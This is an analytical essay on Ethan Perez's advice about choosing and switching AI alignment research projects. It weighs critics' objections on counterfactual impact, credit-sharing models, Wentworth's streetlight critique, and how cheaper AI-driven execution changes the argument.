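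Perez also says in *Tips* that the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first one that works, which is a reason to persist. Whether a researcher has time to reach the twentieth depends on how long each experiment takes, so it makes sense to be much more patient with a stalled project when its experiments are quick.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the next project will be easier. Perez is more likely to be right just after a new kind of model appears, and Bernstein in areas that others have already studied heavily.

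### What the examples leave out

Perez chose these cases himself, and both ended well. He doesn't name the project he dropped for the evaluations, so readers can't check whether it would have succeeded. He also doesn't describe a switch he regrets, so the cases don't show how often switching means abandoning a good project.

The comparison he recommends is also biased towards new ideas. A new project may look promising after one weekend of work, while the current one has had months to run into problems, as Perez's language feedback method eventually did. A fairer comparison would use the trial week to test whatever is most likely to make the new project fail, and would count the time and effort of learning a new area.

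Even then, some valuable work would compare poorly with the alternatives for a long time. For most of the months it took to get RLHF working, a quick prototype of something else could easily have looked more promising.

Research on scientific careers provides some indirect evidence. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, grouped the papers of 3,420 physicists by topic and measured how often a physicist's consecutive papers were on different topics. The most productive 10% switched less often than physicists in general for roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage.

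This fits the advice that beginners should concentrate on one thing, but it doesn't show that switching harms them. Zeng and colleagues point out that people may change topics because the old one was too difficult to be productive in. The sample also includes only people who had published at least 50 papers in one society's journals, which excludes most people with short careers.

Perez's argument is about fields that change quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) examines one such field, machine learning, following 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before deep learning took off in 2013. Bao, Lu and Li scored each researcher's new papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to that person's earlier ones. From 2013, a score 10 points higher went with about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences, but with a citation rank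 about 2 percentile points lower. Before 2013, the score had no clear relationship with citations. The citation results give Perez some support, although the difference is small and citations are a poor measure of whether work makes AI safer.

Both studies rely on published papers, so they miss most projects that were dropped halfway. They also cover changes of topic over years, which differ from the decision a fellow faces in the second month of a project. Researchers could collect more relevant evidence themselves by writing down, at each switch, what they had expected the abandoned project to show, then checking a year or two later whether anyone had shown it.

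## Does quick, opportunistic work make a difference?

A researcher who tests ideas quickly and switches at the right time will finish more projects, but those projects may still change very little. A commenter made this criticism under the interview soon after it appeared, and said their first thought on seeing the title was that Perez was not a model for how to choose projects.

The commenter summed up the method as doing whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this to reliably produce papers that people discuss, but with almost no counterfactual impact, meaning the difference work makes compared with what would have happened without it. In the commenter's view, someone else would probably have done something similar, and the results would be unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it. The commenter criticised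 only how Perez selects projects, and wrote mainly to discourage others from copying him.

The comment is based on a description of Perez's method and doesn't examine any of his papers. The description also leaves out his top-down work and the two-page documents he circulates to find out whether a project would matter if it succeeded. But the description fits how he came to his situational awareness questions, and one of his own stories supports the worry. At DeepMind, a colleague suggested generating test questions with a language model as soon as she heard about his difficulty, and Perez says the idea now sounds obvious. If she thought of it in one conversation, others would probably have tried it before long.

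Some evidence suggests that the work he later built on this idea was influential. Apollo Research's *An opinionated evals reading list* (October 2024) includes the paper on model-written evaluations among its five favourites and calls the idea highly influential. It also warns that the original questions aren't of very high quality because an early Claude model wrote them, and points to a better procedure that others developed. But an influential paper can have little counterfactual impact if somebody else would have published the same idea a few months later, and nobody can observe when that would have happened.

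### What Perez conceded

Perez replied on 12 April 2024, two days after publishing the interview, with some caveats he thought he should have included:

- People who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on selecting projects.
- Bottom-up selection is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. It is less so among machine-learning researchers and, to some extent, in alignment groups that work on language models.
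- He likes it partly because some fairly promising research agendas get too little work, or hardly any. Someone who works quickly and well could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them.
- It is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve.
- Top-down selection is standard in the alignment community. He is excited about it too, and has worked that way himself, as with *Sleeper Agents*.

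Perez concedes a lot here, since the case for bottom-up selection now depends on the claim that the field has good agendas and too few people carrying them out. He doesn't name any of these agendas in the reply, so readers have to judge the claim for themselves.

Beginners may also find it hard to say whether they like Perez's research. One partial answer from the interview is to work with an experienced person even when unsure about the direction. Perez has seen people learn a great deal from Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher with strong and controversial opinions. Some of Perez's collaborators came to disagree with how he does research and left for other directions, and he thinks the experience helped them form their own views.

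The commenter's main point, that someone else would have done the project, is also a strong objection only where good projects are scarce. Where they are plentiful, the other person can do a different one. Suppose a field has ten good projects and four teams, each of which finishes one a year. A fifth team that takes a project another team had planned still raises the year's total to five, provided the other team hears about it in time. If the field has only four good projects, the fifth team adds nothing.

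### Ideas, execution and credit

Perez thought he and the commenter disagreed partly about whether alignment is short of good research directions ("idea-bottlenecked") or of people to carry out the directions it has ("execution-bottlenecked"). He recommended a 2017 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers for thinking about which kind of work makes more difference. Dettmers wrote it after falling out with an academic adviser who believed that only the first person to publish an idea deserves credit for it.

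Dettmers imagines a person who has had every idea in deep learning but can't communicate any of them. This person deserves no credit for what deep learning achieves. If a second person with no ideas of their own can understand the first and explain the ideas to the whole world, the two deserve equal credit, because neither could have achieved anything alone. If the ideas remain useless until a third person makes them work in code, that person deserves an equal share too. Ideas, communication and implementation therefore each earn a third of the credit.

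People who do the same kind of work divide their third equally. If one person has all the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 and everyone else gets 1/3000. If instead 1,000 people have ideas and only one implements them, the implementer gets 1/3 and each person with ideas gets 1/3000. Perez sees a milder version of this second case in alignment, where people have discussed many topics for years without turning them into experiments.

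The model assumes that all three kinds of work matter equally and that everyone within a group contributes the same amount. Most of the disagreement is about the second assumption. If 999 of the 1,000 ideas are bad, a fast implementer will mostly carry out bad ideas, and the scarce skill is recognising the good one. Someone who thinks existing agendas are unpromising can therefore accept Dettmers's arithmetic and still reject Perez's conclusion.

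Dettmers also asks how to divide credit for something that has already happened, which is different from asking what would have happened without one of the people involved. If one person has a good idea that either of two programmers could carry out alone, Dettmers's rule gives half the credit to the person with the idea and a quarter to each programmer, leaving communication aside. One of his readers suggested instead using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds on joining the group, across every order in which the group could assemble. Dettmers thought it fitted the problem quite well.

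| Measure | Person with the idea | Each programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers's rule, with two kinds of work | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Counterfactual impact | the whole result | nothing |

The three people can arrive in six orders. The person with the idea completes a working pair in four of them, and each programmer does so in one, which gives the Shapley values. Counterfactual impact is simpler to calculate. Nothing happens without the idea, but if one programmer is absent, the other does the job.

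The programmers are in the position the commenter had in mind, since they earn credit for work that would have happened anyway. If there were only one programmer, nothing would happen without that person either, and each person's counterfactual impact would be the whole result. Dettmers's model illustrates well why scarcity matters, but it can't show how much difference a particular project makes.

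Perez finds experiments for topics that people already discuss, which is not clearly either coming up with ideas or implementing them. Dettmers describes a loosely similar case, in which one person has all the ideas but can explain them to only one other. That second person has no ideas of their own and can pass on the first person's only to a third, who tells the world. Dettmers scored the three with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points in a network by the links between them. The go-between got 43% of the credit, the person with the ideas 34% and the person who told the world 23%. The percentages depend on an invented network and on the choice of PageRank, but people who connect two groups plausibly matter more than they appear to.

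### Working where progress is easy

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a much broader criticism in a post-mortem of the whole field. He argued that alignment researchers mostly work where progress is easy rather than where the problem lies, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In one of his examples, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she has made no headway, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and feels he is making progress. Bob stays and has something to show newcomers, so over time the field fills with people working on problems like his.

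Perez's advice on switching would also have led Alice to leave her project. After three months without results, it looks worse than almost any alternative, so leaving is a sensible choice for her. But if everyone follows the same rule, these individually sensible choices will drain researchers from the hardest problems.

One of Wentworth's readers thought he was far too confident that Alice's and Bob's approaches were both hopeless. A proof that no solution can exist would be a good reason to give up on a whole class of methods, but nobody has one for eliciting latent knowledge or for debate. The reader suspected that people often call trial and error useless because they stopped at the first apparent obstacle.

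Another commenter pointed out that there are few reliable signs of whether theoretical work is leading anywhere useful, and that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without real-world feedback. A commenter on the other side cited Darwin and Einstein, who both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Neither worked in isolation, however. Another reader noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters, though it is unclear how many were about physics, and that his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with general relativity.

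Even if the field needs slow theoretical work, that work is hard to support. One commenter observed that funders can't easily tell good work from bad when neither shows results for years. This is even harder in a three-month fellowship, so fellowships will tend to favour projects like Bob's, whatever their mentors believe.

The most developed objection came from the history of AI capabilities, where progress came from work that had looked superficial. For a long time, many language and vision researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that could never amount to understanding, and people looked down on simply making the networks bigger because it wasn't novel. The commenter recalled that GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics and that hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power.

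Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work is bad, but he complained that in alignment the ideas that spread best are bad ones. One test he proposed is whether work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. The commenter replied that the ideas that spread best in capabilities research were often wrong too. They agreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Wentworth thought it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

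The capabilities story is good evidence that simple experiments can matter before anyone can explain why. It is weaker evidence for following what other people talk about, because scaling was unfashionable when it mattered most. Capabilities researchers could also watch their models' scores rise, while alignment has no comparable measure of overall progress.

Starting from the most important problem can also fail. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes a team that tried to identify the single most important problem in alignment and then think of ways to learn about it. The team struggled to come up with ideas, and couldn't be sure it had the right problem without doing some research first. It concluded that it would be better to list several very important problems and look for a clever idea that would make progress on any of them. This is close to Perez's approach to adversarial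 robustness. It also answers part of Wentworth's criticism, as long as the list includes problems that are hard to make progress on.

### If execution becomes cheap

Perez's reply relied on execution being scarce in 2024. AI agents have since taken over much of the work of coding and running experiments, so execution is probably less scarce now, although researchers haven't measured this for alignment as a whole.

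In Dettmers's terms, the agents are extra implementers. If one person could carry out an idea in 2024 and the equivalent of 1,000 can now, each implementer's share of the credit falls from 1/3 to 1/3000. The effect should be largest for experiments with a clear score, which suit agents best. Easy results will also be found sooner, because dozens of people can give an agent the same obvious idea on the afternoon a new model comes out. This makes the commenter's objection stronger than it was when Perez replied to it.

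The start-up Coordinal Research ran into a version of this problem. Mehta and Thibodeau wanted to automate safety research with a system that would take a written request, such as repeating a paper's result with one change, run the experiment and return a report. Mehta stopped work on it in 2026 and concluded that AI companies build most tools of this kind by default, faster than an outside group can. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had made one of Coordinal's early systems redundant. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, Mehta raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624, but newer models soon matched or beat the results.

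Coordinal also had trouble raising money and tried to do too much at once, so its failure has several explanations. AI companies also want general research tools for their own purposes. But Perez's argument is about neglected agendas, and an experiment on a neglected safety question is less likely to get done by default.

Someone has to turn a vague concern into an experiment and check that the agents didn't cheat, and those skills are probably still scarce. Several of Perez's stories in the interview are about the first, so his approach may hold up better than his phrase about executing quickly suggests.

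Quick tests would also be useful in a field that is short of ideas. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that if ideas are the bottleneck, the field should back many unusual ones and expect only a few to succeed. It recommends prizes, programmes that help people develop new agendas, and more outreach, because most smart people work outside AI safety. Anyone who backs many unusual ideas needs to find out quickly which ones fail, and could use Perez's tests for this even if they reject his way of finding topics.

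### Who recommends the advice

Several courses and reading lists include Perez's advice. This shows that somebody thought it worth reading, but not that people who follow it choose better projects. The lists tend to give more reasons for recommending *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* than for the interview.

*A reading list for generalists* (June 2026) collects the 18 pieces its author found most helpful. It lists the interview under strategy, without comment. *Tips* is in a separate group on leading projects. The author recommends it for its advice on making work easy for others to follow and on setting realistic timelines, and thinks it would help people in any field who work under a manager. Neither reason has much to do with choosing a project.

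The same list recommends a comment by the researcher Richard Ngo replying to a long attack on the usefulness of interpretability. The list's author takes from it the general lesson that a critic can refute one justification after another for a bottom-up line of research without conclusively discrediting the research itself. This is a fair defence of early-stage work, but it gets less convincing the longer the work goes on without anyone finding a justification that withstands criticism.

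The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) recommends a 2024 piece by Perez in the last session of its course. MAIA's *Week 8* lists the piece as "Bottom-Up Alignment Research". Neither post has that title, but it probably refers to the interview, where Perez uses the term. The session teaches students to prioritise experiments by how much they will learn and to keep experiment loops short. Students also consider which problems are tractable, neglected or high-impact, a question the commenter thought Perez neglected.

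Apollo Research is the most explicit about which parts of the advice it accepts and which it doesn't. Its evaluations team lists *Tips* as core reading, calls it a great resource and says it fits the team's own approach. This opinion isn't entirely independent, since Jérémy Scheurer, who worked with Perez on language feedback, helped write the reading list, and Balesni contributed to it.

The interview appears only among the list's optional readings, with a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo. Hobbhahn likes the direction but thinks Perez undervalues theoretical insight and "thinking for a day before running an experiment", which can show that some experiments aren't needed. If an experiment would take a researcher five days, a day of thought saves time on average when it has more than a 20% chance of showing that the experiment is unnecessary. If each experiment takes an hour,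 the day would have to rule out about eight of them.
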